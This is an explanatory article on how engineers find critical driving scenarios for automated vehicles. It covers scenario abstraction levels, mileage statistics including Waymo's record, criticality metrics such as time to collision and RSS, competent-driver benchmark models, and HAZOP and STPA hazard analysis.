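# Identifying critical driving scenarios for the safety assurance of automated vehicles

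## What a critical driving scenario is and why driving more miles does not find them all

Critical scenario identification is the branch of vehicle safety engineering that looks for traffic situations in which a self-driving vehicle could cause harm. Developers need to know these situations before release so they can design the vehicle to handle them safely and test it in them. They also have to show that their search was thorough. This is difficult because a practically infinite number of situations can occur on the road, and nearly all of them are harmless.

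The system under test is an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task for sustained periods without human supervision. Driverless taxis use one. Lane-keeping and cruise control in ordinary cars don't count as an ADS because a person has to watch the road the whole time. Engineers call the vehicle that the ADS drives in a test the ego vehicle. No ADS is built for all roads in all weather, so the developer specifies an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system is meant to drive in. An ODD might be the surface streets of one city, below 70 km/h and without snow.

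A scenario is a short stretch of traffic inside or at the edge of that domain. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) follows the usual definition, in which a scene is a snapshot of the road, the objects on it and their relations, and a scenario is the development from one scene to the next. *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) puts the typical length at about ten seconds. A critical scenario is one with a potential for harm that designers or testers must consider explicitly. Many critical scenarios are ordinary, such as coming up behind a slower car, which can be fatal. Engineers use separate terms, "corner case" and "edge case", for unusual situations.

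### Writing a scenario down

The ego vehicle is driving at 16 m/s (58 km/h) behind a car travelling at 8 m/s in the same lane, with 20 m between their bumpers. The gap shrinks by 8 m every second, so the cars will collide after 2.5 seconds if neither changes speed.

Engineers describe such a situation at three levels of abstraction. The functional scenario is in words: "the ego vehicle approaches a slower car in its lane". The logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range, say 10 to 20 m/s for the ego vehicle, 0 to 9 m/s for the car ahead and 10 to 50 m for the gap. The concrete scenario has one value for each parameter: 16 m/s, 8 m/s, 20 m. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, write this formally. A logical scenario $L$ with $n$ parameters, whose ranges are $V_1, \dots,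 V_n$, spans the space

$$\mathcal{V}_L = V_1 \times \cdots \times V_n \subseteq \mathbb{R}^n,$$

and a concrete scenario is a single point in it. Developers can also attach probabilities to the ranges, or rules about which values may occur together.

The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly with each added parameter. In steps of 1 m/s and 1 m, the three ranges above give 11 × 10 × 41 = 4,510 scenarios. Adding the height of the sun and the intensity of the rain, with ten values each, raises the total to 451,000, and these cover only a few seconds of driving behind one other car on one stretch of road.

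Replacing a scenario's description in words with parameters also leaves out some of the cases it covered. For example, "a slower car" includes a car with a ladder sticking out two metres behind its bumper, but the three parameters don't describe the ladder. Zhang and colleagues assume that a logical scenario always covers less than the functional scenario it came from, because nobody can list every relevant parameter. They regard the same mismatch in the ODD, between the domain described in words and the domain described by parameters, as a major source of gaps in a system's specification.

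To list parameters more systematically, many engineers describe a scenario in six layers, an approach that grew out of PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated vehicles. Riedmaier and colleagues trace the first five layers to one publication and say the sixth was added later.

| Layer | What belongs in it | In the closing-car example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Course, slope and surface | Straight, level, dry |
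| 2. Traffic infrastructure | Signs, signals, traffic rules | 60 km/h limit |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks, closures, diversions | None |
| 4. Objects | Vehicles and people, and how they move | Car 20 m ahead at 8 m/s, ego vehicle at 16 m/s |
| 5. Environment | Weather, light, temperature | Clear, low sun ahead |
| 6. Digital information | Maps, radio messages to and from the vehicle | Current map, no messages |

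The layers work as a checklist. An engineer who has spent weeks varying the speeds and the gap can see that layer 3 is still empty. But the layers are only headings, and someone still has to think of what goes under them, like the ladder. Zhang and colleagues add a layer zero for conditions inside the ego vehicle, such as the state of its other systems.

### What has to coincide for harm to occur

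Car makers have long practised functional safety, which deals with faults in hardware and software and is governed by the standard ISO 26262. It assumes that a vehicle that works to specification is safe. This assumption fails for an ADS in two ways. The specification may be incomplete, because its writers could not foresee every condition on an open road. Some functions, especially those that learn from examples, also perform imperfectly even when every component works. For example, a detector will occasionally miss a car. Both problems are functional insufficiencies, which can cause harm even though nothing has broken. The safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covered by ISO 21448, is the absence of unreasonable risk from such insufficiencies.

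An insufficiency can remain in the software for years without consequence. Zhang and colleagues describe how one leads to an injury. A triggering condition, such as glare, makes one function react wrongly, so the camera software stops detecting the car ahead. Other functions may correct the error, because the tracking software stores the car's recent position and the radar may still detect it. If they don't, the error affects the whole vehicle, which does not brake when it should. Even then, nobody gets hurt unless the vehicle is in a dangerous traffic situation at that moment.

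In the closing-car example, the danger depends on the glare coinciding with a closing gap. Glare that blinds the ADS for a tenth of a second shortens the 20 m gap by 0.8 m. If the glare lasts two seconds, the gap shrinks by 16 m, and when the ADS can detect the other car again, it is 4 m behind it and half a second from a collision. If the car ahead also drives at 16 m/s, the gap stays at 20 m and the same two seconds of blindness do no harm. If the gap is closing but there is no glare, the ADS brakes for the slower car as it would in ordinary traffic.

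Harm therefore requires both sufficiently long glare and a fast approach to another car, which makes it rare. Suppose that such glare occurs once in 10,000 miles, and that the ego vehicle spends a thousandth of its miles closing fast on another car. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 10 million miles. They probably aren't independent, since the same low sun may have made the driver ahead slow down. They could therefore coincide much more often, and multiplying their separately measured frequencies is a risky way to estimate the true rate.

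Zhang and colleagues hold that an ADS should tolerate a certain amount of misbehaviour by other road users, and that the ODD should cover all the behaviour it has to tolerate. An ADS that cannot cope with a tolerable mistake has a functional insufficiency. If another road user does something beyond that, the vehicle has left its ODD. The line between these two cases is blurred because, as Zhang and colleagues concede, no method exists for defining an ODD completely.

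ISO 21448 sorts all scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows the scenario and whether the system is safe in it. Closing on a slower car in good light is known and safe once the developer has tested it. Closing on the same car while driving into low sun is known and unsafe from when an engineer discovers the problem until somebody fixes it or takes low sun out of the ODD. Unknown scenarios that the system would handle safely are no cause for worry. The field exists because of the unknown unsafe scenarios. A developer has to discover these, which moves them into the known unsafe area, before starting to fix them.

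According to Zhang and colleagues, a scenario can be unknown either because it contains a factor no one had thought of, like the ladder, or because it combines familiar factors in a way no one had tried. This difference affects the choice of method because a computer can work through combinations of known parameters but cannot vary a parameter that is missing from its list. Neurohr and colleagues point out that even a complete set of scenarios may be incomplete by the time the vehicle is on the road, because new kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change, and human drivers start to behave differently around automated vehicles.

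### How many miles would be enough

The obvious alternative is to let the vehicle drive for a very long time and count what goes wrong. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how long the vehicle would have to drive.

Let $p$ be the probability of a fatal event in any one mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

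Suppose a fleet has in fact driven $n$ miles without a death. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ gives

$$p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the year Kalra and Paddock used. To bring the upper bound on its death rate down to this figure, a fleet must drive $n = 3 / (1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

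Bounding the fatality rate takes the fewest miles when no deaths occur. If one death occurs, the factor of 3 rises to about 4.74 and the distance to roughly 435 million miles. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a fleet with the human rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and have 96 deaths. Injury rates take far fewer miles to test. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, an injury-free fleet could be shown to match the human rate after about 4 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", at least for deaths and at least before release.

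### What Waymo's mileage can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In 2016, when the fleet that became Waymo's had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, 275 million miles had seemed out of reach. Waymo compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, adjusting for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Its vehicles were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. These counts include every such crash in which a Waymo vehicle hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

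The company has an interest in the answer, so an outside check is useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published one in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate, and its injury-crash rate was 81% below. The result varied by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

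The evidence is strong that, on these streets and over this period, the fleet hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers did. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, even though Waymo's 271 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, because RAND's figure assumes a record without a death and Waymo's includes at least one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 serious crashes, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle that was turning into a parking lot, was thrown into the path of another car, and died. Waymo may well have been blameless, but the human benchmark also includes deaths in which the driver was blameless. Even if this were the only death in the whole record, the upper bound would be 4.74 divided by 271.3 million, or about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate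 of 1.09. The comparison is rough, since 1.09 is an average over all American roads. Waymo reports that it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatalities.

### Why the miles leave scenarios undiscovered

A crash rate is an average over everything the fleet met, so it can't be used to identify the dangerous scenarios the fleet has never met, and there could be many. As an invented example, suppose an ODD has 1,000 kinds of dangerous scenario, each of which occurs at random once per 100 million miles on average. The chance that a fleet misses a given kind for 271.3 million miles is $e^{-2.713}$, or 6.6%. About 66 kinds would therefore remain undiscovered, and together they would occur once every 1.5 million miles. Understanding AI put Waymo's driving at almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025. At that pace, the fleet would encounter these undiscovered kinds about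 ten times in the next month. If each kind occurred only once per billion miles, three-quarters of them would still be undiscovered after 271.3 million miles.

There is a good reply to this. Whatever the undiscovered scenarios are, the harm they do is already part of the measured rate, so if the rate is low, they cannot matter much in total. For injuries in Waymo's present service the reply seems to me[...]

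## Deciding what counts as critical

Searching for critical scenarios requires a rule for recognising them. The rule has to cover more than collisions, because collisions are rare and a vehicle that passes within centimetres of a cyclist has also shown a problem. Engineers therefore calculate a criticality metric, a number that expresses how close a situation came to harm, and call the scenario critical if the number crosses a threshold. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) compared 43 such metrics in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*. One metric can rate a few seconds of traffic as critical when another does not, so the scenarios a search finds depend on the metric chosen.

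### Measuring the danger

The best-known metric is time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users touch if both carry on as they are. For an ego vehicle at speed $v_e$ behind a slower car at speed $v_l$, with a gap $d$ between them,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_e - v_l}.$$

In the closing-car example, the TTC is 20/8 = 2.5 seconds. If the ego vehicle is no faster than the car ahead, the formula predicts no collision and the TTC is infinite.

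This version only covers movement along the road. Suppose a car in the next lane is level with the ego vehicle, at the same speed, and drifts towards it at 0.5 m/s across a gap of 1 m. Their sides will touch in two seconds, but the longitudinal TTC never registers a collision because neither car is gaining on the other. The two-dimensional version compares the patches of ground, $B_1$ and $B_2$, that the two vehicles will cover $\tau$ seconds from now:

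$$\text{TTC}(t) = \min\left(\{\tau \ge 0 : B_1(t+\tau) \cap B_2(t+\tau) \neq \emptyset\} \cup \{\infty\}\right).$$

For the drifting car it gives the correct two seconds. The result now depends on how the engineer models the vehicles' shapes and predicts their paths. For example, two cars might approach a crossing at right angles, both at 10 m/s, with their centres 30 m and 33 m from the point where their paths meet. If the model treats them as points, they miss each other by 0.3 seconds and the TTC is infinite. But cars 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide would collide after 3.0 seconds. For this reason, Westhofen and colleagues advise against relying on TTC alone at urban intersections.

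Even with the right shapes, TTC stays infinite in a near miss. If the second car starts 45 m away, the first clears the shared patch of road after 3.3 seconds and the second enters it after 4.2. Post-encroachment time (PET) measures this margin:

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{entry}}(\text{second car}) - t_{\text{exit}}(\text{first car}) = 0.9 \text{ s}.$$

An analyst can only calculate PET once both cars have passed. PET also doesn't show how the margin came about. A driver who brakes in panic at the edge of the junction and then waits five seconds gets the same comfortable value as one who gives way calmly.

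Required deceleration measures how hard the ego vehicle has to brake. At a constant deceleration $a$, it uses up $(v_e - v_l)^2/2a$ metres of the gap while it slows to the other car's speed. Setting this equal to $d$ gives

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{(v_e - v_l)^2}{2d}.$$

In the example, the required deceleration is 8²/(2 × 20) = 1.6 m/s², which is gentle braking. If the ego vehicle takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 12 m and the required deceleration rises to 2.7 m/s². A car that can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road can easily manage either. On ice, where the tyres might manage only 1.5 m/s², the car could not brake hard enough to avoid a collision even if it reacted instantly, although the TTC is 2.5 seconds on both surfaces.

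The formula assumes that the car ahead holds its speed. If it brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the ego vehicle needs 5.1 m/s² to stop in time, or 13.7 m/s² after a one-second delay, which is more than an ordinary car can do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that engineers at the company Mobileye published in 2017, builds this possibility into a minimum following distance:

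$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_e\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_e + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_l^2}{2B}\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the ego vehicle's response time, $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time, $b$ is its guaranteed minimum braking afterwards, and $B$ is the maximum braking expected of the car ahead. The first three terms sum to the distance the ego vehicle covers before it stops, and the last subtracts the stopping distance of the car ahead.

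Whether a gap counts as too short depends largely on the values chosen for the four parameters. With $\rho$ = 1 s, $a$ = 2, $b$ = 4 and $B$ = 8 m/s², the safe distance in the closing-car example is 53.5 m, so the 20 m gap is far too short. With a half-second response, no acceleration and 8 m/s² of braking for both cars, the safe distance is exactly 20 m.

RSS covers tailgating, which the other formulas miss. A car following 5 m behind another at the same 16 m/s has an infinite TTC and a required deceleration of zero, but RSS requires a distance of at least 8 m even with the lenient parameters. Westhofen and colleagues note that RSS also has gaps, including slopes, changing road surfaces and uncertainty in what the vehicle perceives. Its test for a dangerous situation gives only a yes or no, so it cannot rank scenarios by danger, which a search for increasingly dangerous ones requires.

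### Moving the threshold

Published TTC thresholds differ by a factor of six. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) counts every moment with a TTC below 3 seconds as critical. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated scenarios, classifies a TTC below 1 second as a near miss and below 0.5 seconds as unsafe. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tests a UN regulation's driver model, which brakes only when TTC is below 2 seconds.

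The table shows how much the choice of TTC limit matters for the logical scenario from the previous section, which has 4,510 combinations of speeds and gap. It counts the combinations whose TTC is below each limit at the start, before anyone reacts.

| TTC limit | Closing-car example (2.5 s) | Combinations below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | Critical | 2,353 (52%) |
| 2 s | Not critical | 1,250 (28%) |
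| 1 s | Not critical | 220 (5%) |
| 0.5 s | Not critical | 0 |

No single TTC limit is right for all speeds. The required deceleration is the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so at a given TTC, a faster closing speed requires harder braking. A car that closes at 30 m/s on a motorway queue 75 m ahead has a TTC of 2.5 seconds and needs 6 m/s² of braking, or 10 m/s² if braking starts a second later. A car that is parking and moves towards another at 2 m/s from 2 m away has a TTC of 1 second but needs only 1 m/s². A limit of 2 seconds would therefore classify the parking manoeuvre as critical and exclude the motorway queue.

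TTC also does not measure how severe the crash would be. Westhofen and colleagues cite a model in which the probability of a death is roughly $(\Delta v / 31.74)^4$, where $\Delta v$ is a vehicle's change of speed in the crash, in m/s. If neither driver brakes and the cars weigh the same, each changes speed by half the closing speed. The probability of a death is then about 1 in 4,000 for the closing car and 1 in 20 for the motorway queue.

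The right limit also depends on its purpose. An engineer filtering recorded driving wants high sensitivity, meaning the filter catches a large share of the truly critical situations, and can tolerate false alarms at first. An engineer setting a pass mark for a test can tolerate far fewer. Calculating sensitivity requires knowing which situations were truly critical, but there is little evidence on this. According to *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026), metrics of this kind mostly reflect their built-in assumptions about motion and are not directly calibrated against real collisions. Westhofen and colleagues found no published evidence for many of the properties they assessed, so they relied on expert judgement.

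The usual remedy is to use several metrics. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) sort them into five families, based on trajectories, manoeuvres, crash energy, uncertainty and combinations of these. They conclude that none suits every scenario. When choosing metrics for a left turn across oncoming traffic, Westhofen and colleagues kept 14 of the 43, including PET and required deceleration but not TTC.

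The choice of metric sometimes matters less. Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023), in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, simulated a right turn in which other vehicles hide a pedestrian from the ego vehicle. They assessed about 400 runs using both distance and worst-case time-to-collision, which assumes that each road user takes the most dangerous path open to it. The dangerous runs fell in the same narrow band of parameter values under both metrics.

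### Hard for any vehicle, or only for this one

Some scenarios are hard for any vehicle. In 1,078 of the 4,510 combinations, about a quarter, a car that reacts after one second and then brakes at 8 m/s² still hits the car ahead. Better software could react sooner or steer, but physical limits on braking and steering would remain. Many of these combinations also need an explanation for how the ego vehicle got there. A sensible driver wouldn't be travelling at 20 m/s only 10 m behind a stationary car unless something had hidden that car or it had just pulled out.

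Other scenarios are critical only for a particular system. Suppose one vehicle in the closing-car example brakes immediately at 4 m/s². Its TTC never falls below the initial 2.5 seconds. A second vehicle brakes just as hard but a second later, and its TTC falls to 1.4 seconds. If a TTC below 2 seconds counts as critical, the same concrete scenario is critical only for the second vehicle. The TTC at the start depends on the initial situation, while the lowest TTC during the run also depends on how the vehicle responds.

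In a second experiment, Schütt and colleagues had the ego vehicle turn at a T-junction while another car crossed its path. They explored the same logical scenario three times, with a cautious, a normal and an aggressive ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's behaviour partly determines when and where the two cars meet, so parameter values that are dangerous for one driving style may not be dangerous for another.

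A developer needs both scenarios that are hard for any vehicle and scenarios that are hard for a particular system. The general scenarios can go into a catalogue shared by many developers, and they stay useful when the software changes. System-specific scenarios, such as glare that blinds one make of camera, reveal functional insufficiencies that the developer has to fix. A new software version may remove some of these insufficiencies and create others.

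A metric's meaning can depend on whether a human or an ADS is driving. Time to brake is the time left before braking can no longer prevent a crash. For people, who mostly respond to hazards by braking, a value of zero almost certainly indicates a critical situation. Westhofen and colleagues point out that an ADS might still steer out of the way at the last moment, so treating zero as critical would produce more false alarms for an ADS.

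### Metrics and perceived risk

Since crashes are too rare to calibrate most metrics, researchers have also studied what people find dangerous. Westhofen and colleagues report a comparison for car-following and merging in which reaction times suggested a critical time to brake of 1 second, but subjects experienced the situation as critical at 0.6 seconds.

A much larger study, *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), reconstructed a curve of perceived risk over time for each driving clip, because a single rating doesn't show how the sense of danger rises and falls. It calibrated the curves with 2,164 participants' judgements of how severe the scenarios were relative to each other. In a clip of close car-following, perceived risk stayed high throughout, with a time-averaged score of 5.41. TTC is a poor guide to this kind of driving,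 because a car that follows closely at a matched speed isn't closing the gap.

The same rating corresponded to different average levels of risk in different types of scenario. The risk curves also differed in shape, with the median of an index of how concentrated the risk was in time ranging from 0.44 to 0.64 across four types. A threshold fitted to people's ratings of one type of scenario may therefore be wrong for another.

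In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build driver perception into the metric itself. They combined a model of the danger a driver perceives at each point ahead with a physical model that includes kinetic energy, then trained a network to predict the combined risk from recorded traffic. On the FLUID dataset, the network achieved an AUC of 0.792, meaning it would rank a random hazardous segment above a random harmless one about 79% of the time. This was 9.1% better than an existing method, PODAR. The training labels came from the combined risk model rather than drivers' ratings, so the score is weak evidence that people would rank the segments the same way.

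Perceived risk also gives a tester only limited information. A passenger in the closing-car scenario may feel quite safe because they can see the car ahead and don't know that glare has hidden it from the camera.

### The competent and careful driver

Metrics can show that a situation was dangerous, but not whether the ADS should have coped with it. If a car swerves into the lane 3 m ahead, it may be impossible for any driver to avoid a collision. Regulators use a competent and careful human driver as the standard. If such a driver would have avoided the collision, the ADS should have too.

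UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021 for automated lane-keeping systems, includes two computer models of this driver. Manufacturers and authorities can use them as guidance on which collisions are preventable when another car cuts in, when a car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or when the car ahead brakes.

The first model uses fixed limits. Suppose the slower car in the running example starts in the next lane and cuts in, and the gap is 20 m when it has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The model driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. By then the gap is 10.8 m and the TTC is 1.35 seconds, below the model's 2-second limit, so the driver brakes. The deceleration builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds, and the ego vehicle slows to the other car's speed with about 4 m left between them.

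The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars will go and brakes in proportion to the threat, gently at first and at up to 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a large US study that recorded ordinary people's driving. In each case, a slower car had cut in and the driver had avoided it by braking. The researchers reconstructed each event without the driver's braking and kept the car at constant speed until the model began braking. When the car did not react, 24 of the 38 reconstructed events ended in a crash.

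| | Fixed-limit model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 or fewer |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-limit model reacted late because its reaction time starts only once the other car has left the middle of its lane, and is the same however fast that car is moving sideways. All three crashes involved quick lane changes. At the closing speed in the running example, the gap shrinks by 4 m in half a second. The model would therefore classify some cut-ins as unpreventable even though ordinary drivers avoid crashing in them, and an ADS that crashed in them would be excused.

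The sample is small and covers only cut-ins. It also excludes drivers who crashed, which makes human drivers look better than they are, but probably not by much, since only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. The researchers think the drivers, two-thirds of whom were under 35, were about average or worse. A competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than they did, so I think the case against the fixed-limit model is strong.

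The case against the Fuzzy Safety Model is less clear. It braked more than 2 seconds before the human in five events and once reacted to a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues argue that a competent driver doesn't brake at every small sideways movement, and that a model that does could make a collision look preventable when no human would have prevented it. But its designers intended it to brake early and mildly, and easing off in good time is arguably what "careful" means. The dispute is partly about the standard itself, and more crash data won't settle that.

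*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the choice of parameters used to describe a scenario also affects the outcome of the preventability assessment, and that the size of the effect depends on the driver model and the test criteria.

Newer rules keep the benchmark but don't tie it to one model. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for ADS (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, draft regulation 185, will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object (United Nations, 2026). It requires ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver "as a general concept". UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows manufacturers to use a reference driver, a list of expected behaviours or both, and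 doesn't presume that any of these is better.

Britain is leaning towards defining safe driving by a set of behaviours. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, proposes ten, such as predicting hazards and adapting to the weather. The department decided against a numerical target because early deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets one. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard of a careful and competent driver was too low for machines, while others pointed out that it is higher than the standard of the average driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk.

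Behaviours are easier to agree on than reaction times, and an examiner can judge them on a test drive. But they are less useful for sorting thousands of simulated collisions. Requiring a vehicle to "respond to hazards proactively" does not settle whether it should have avoided a cut-in at 12 m. To decide that, the tester still needs a model driver with a reaction time and a braking limit. Under the UN guidance, manufacturers should explain how they arrived at their model driver.

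## Deriving scenarios from expert knowledge

Engineers need a scenario before they can apply a criticality metric or a model driver to it. Knowledge-based methods supply scenarios through expert analysis of the system, the traffic rules and the ODD. This analysis can start once a design exists on paper, before there is a vehicle to test. It can also find dangers that don't cause human drivers to crash and are therefore absent from records of their crashes. For example, a steel crash barrier can reflect radar waves so that an ADS detects an object that isn't there.

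*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes where this analysis fits in SOTIF work. Developers first identify the hazards that the specified system could create and set criteria for the risk that may remain. They then search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and revisit the hazards as results come in.

### Guide words

A common starting point is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed in the 1970s. A group of specialists applies a list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "too late", to each function of a system and asks what would happen if the function deviated in that way.

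Engineers in the PEGASUS project adapted HAZOP for a planned "highway chauffeur", an ADS for German motorways at up to 130 km/h. They used 22 guide words, including some that suit sensors and software, such as "outdated" and "physically not possible". In the first pass, they combined each basic traffic situation with each basic manoeuvre and asked how the vehicle as a whole could behave wrongly. This pass requires almost no knowledge of the design, so another developer with the same ODD can reuse the results. In the second pass, they applied the guide words to the input, computation and output of every function. For a system with five functions, this gives 5 × 3 × 22 = 330 questions per traffic situation.

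Suppose an ADS with a camera and a radar drives along a city street at 14 m/s (50 km/h). A pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 m ahead and hesitates in the lane. The ADS takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². It covers 7 m before braking and 12.25 m while braking, so it stops 10.75 m short of the pedestrian. The table shows what happens under five deviations.

| Function | Guide word | Deviation | Result |
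|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the pedestrian | No | No report at all | Hits the pedestrian at 14 m/s |
| Detect the pedestrian | Too late | Report comes 1 s late | Hits the pedestrian at 7.2 m/s |
| Estimate the distance | Too large | ADS brakes just hard enough to stop at 45 m | Hits the pedestrian at 8.8 m/s |
| Brake | Stopped too soon | Brakes release after 1 s | Hits the pedestrian at 6 m/s |
| Brake | Provided in inappropriate context | Hard braking on an empty road | Car behind may run into the ego vehicle |

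At 14 m/s, it takes 0.77 seconds to cover the spare 10.75 m. A report that comes less than 0.77 seconds late therefore does no harm, but a later one leads to a collision.

### From the missed pedestrian back to low sun

Guide words describe what goes wrong but often not why. To find the causes, engineers draw a fault tree, which starts from the harmful event and works down through the combinations of causes that could produce it. Classical fault trees contain only failures of the system's own parts. An ADS can miss a pedestrian with every part intact, so the PEGASUS engineers added "inhibit gates", which let an error pass up the tree only while a stated environmental condition holds. A simple tree for the late report looks like this:

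- The ADS reports the pedestrian more than 0.77 s late, because **both** of these happen:
  - The camera misses the pedestrian, because **either**
    - bright parts of the image turn white (only if the sun is low and ahead), or
    - dirt covers the lens.
  - The radar misses the pedestrian, because **either**
    - a strong echo drowns out the pedestrian's weak one (only if a van is parked beside them), or
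    - the radar has a hardware fault.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) explains the physics of the first camera branch. The value that a camera records for a pixel is roughly

$$p = L \, t \, G \, k,$$

where $L$ is the brightness of that part of the scene, $t$ the exposure time, $G$ the gain and $k$ a constant that depends on the sensor. Above a maximum value, the pixel is white and all detail disappears. The camera sets $t$ and $G$ from the average brightness of the previous frame. When the vehicle comes out from under a bridge into low sun, the settings still suit the shade, and the pedestrian's outline can vanish. Usually the camera corrects this in the next frame, which at 30 frames per second costs far less than 0.77 seconds. But if the light is extremely intense, as it is when the sun itself is in the picture,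 the white area can persist.

Minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event. This tree has four, since either camera cause can coincide with either radar cause. Only one, low sun and a parked van, involves no dirt or broken parts.

A cut set still does not specify the dangerous traffic situation. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a test scenario as a triggering condition combined with an operational situation. Here, the functional scenario might be: "Shortly before sunset, the ego vehicle drives west along a city street. A pedestrian steps out beside a parked van and hesitates in the lane." The order of events also matters, because the sun has to blind the camera when the pedestrian steps out and for long enough afterwards. Adding ranges for the sun's height, the ego vehicle's speed and the distance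 to the pedestrian turns the functional scenario into a logical scenario.

The highway chauffeur analysis produced a scenario of the same kind. Fog impairs the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The ego vehicle then enters a tunnel, where poor light impairs the cameras, and a much slower car moves into its lane from the left, outside the front radar's field of view. An engineer who tested these familiar conditions one at a time might have found nothing wrong.

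The project showed that engineers could carry out the procedure on a realistic design, but not what share of the real hazards they found. The developers left a comparison with other techniques for later and expected that only hazard rates in real traffic could show how well the method works.

### Unsafe control without a failed part

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from control instead of deviations in single functions. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains, it addresses hazards that arise among components that each work as designed. The analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers: the planning software commands the brakes, for example, and the perception software feeds information back to the planner. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

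1. The controller doesn't give it when the situation requires it.
2. The controller gives it when it is dangerous.
3. It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops too soon or lasts too long.

For each unsafe command, the analyst writes a constraint, such as "the planner must command braking within half a second of a pedestrian entering the lane". The analyst then looks for ways the control loop could violate it.

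To avoid false alarms, tracking software may report an object to the planner only after the camera has detected it in three consecutive frames. If low sun flickering through a row of trees hides a pedestrian in every third frame, the tracker never gets three detections in a row, so the planner receives no report and the vehicle doesn't brake. Every component has still met its specification if the camera is allowed to miss single frames. An analyst doing a HAZOP of the camera alone might well have dismissed the missing frames as harmless.

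HAZOP and STPA overlap. Three of the guide words in the PEGASUS list, including "stopped too soon", come from STPA, and a careful team could find the flickering-sun problem with either. STPA makes it easier to find because the analyst has to draw the feedback from camera to planner and ask how it could mislead. With both techniques, the analyst still has to add the traffic situation, and neither estimates how often that situation occurs.

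### Listing every manoeuvre

Engineers can also list traffic situations systematically instead of relying on a group to think of them. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association combines four types of road (plain road, merge, branch and intersection) with the ego vehicle's manoeuvre and the position and movement of another vehicle. Removing impossible combinations leaves 58 functional scenarios: 16 on plain roads, 12 at merges, 12 at branches and 18 at intersections. The association adds eight pedestrian scenarios by combining two types of road, two ego manoeuvres on each, and whether the pedestrian is already in the vehicle's path or enters it.

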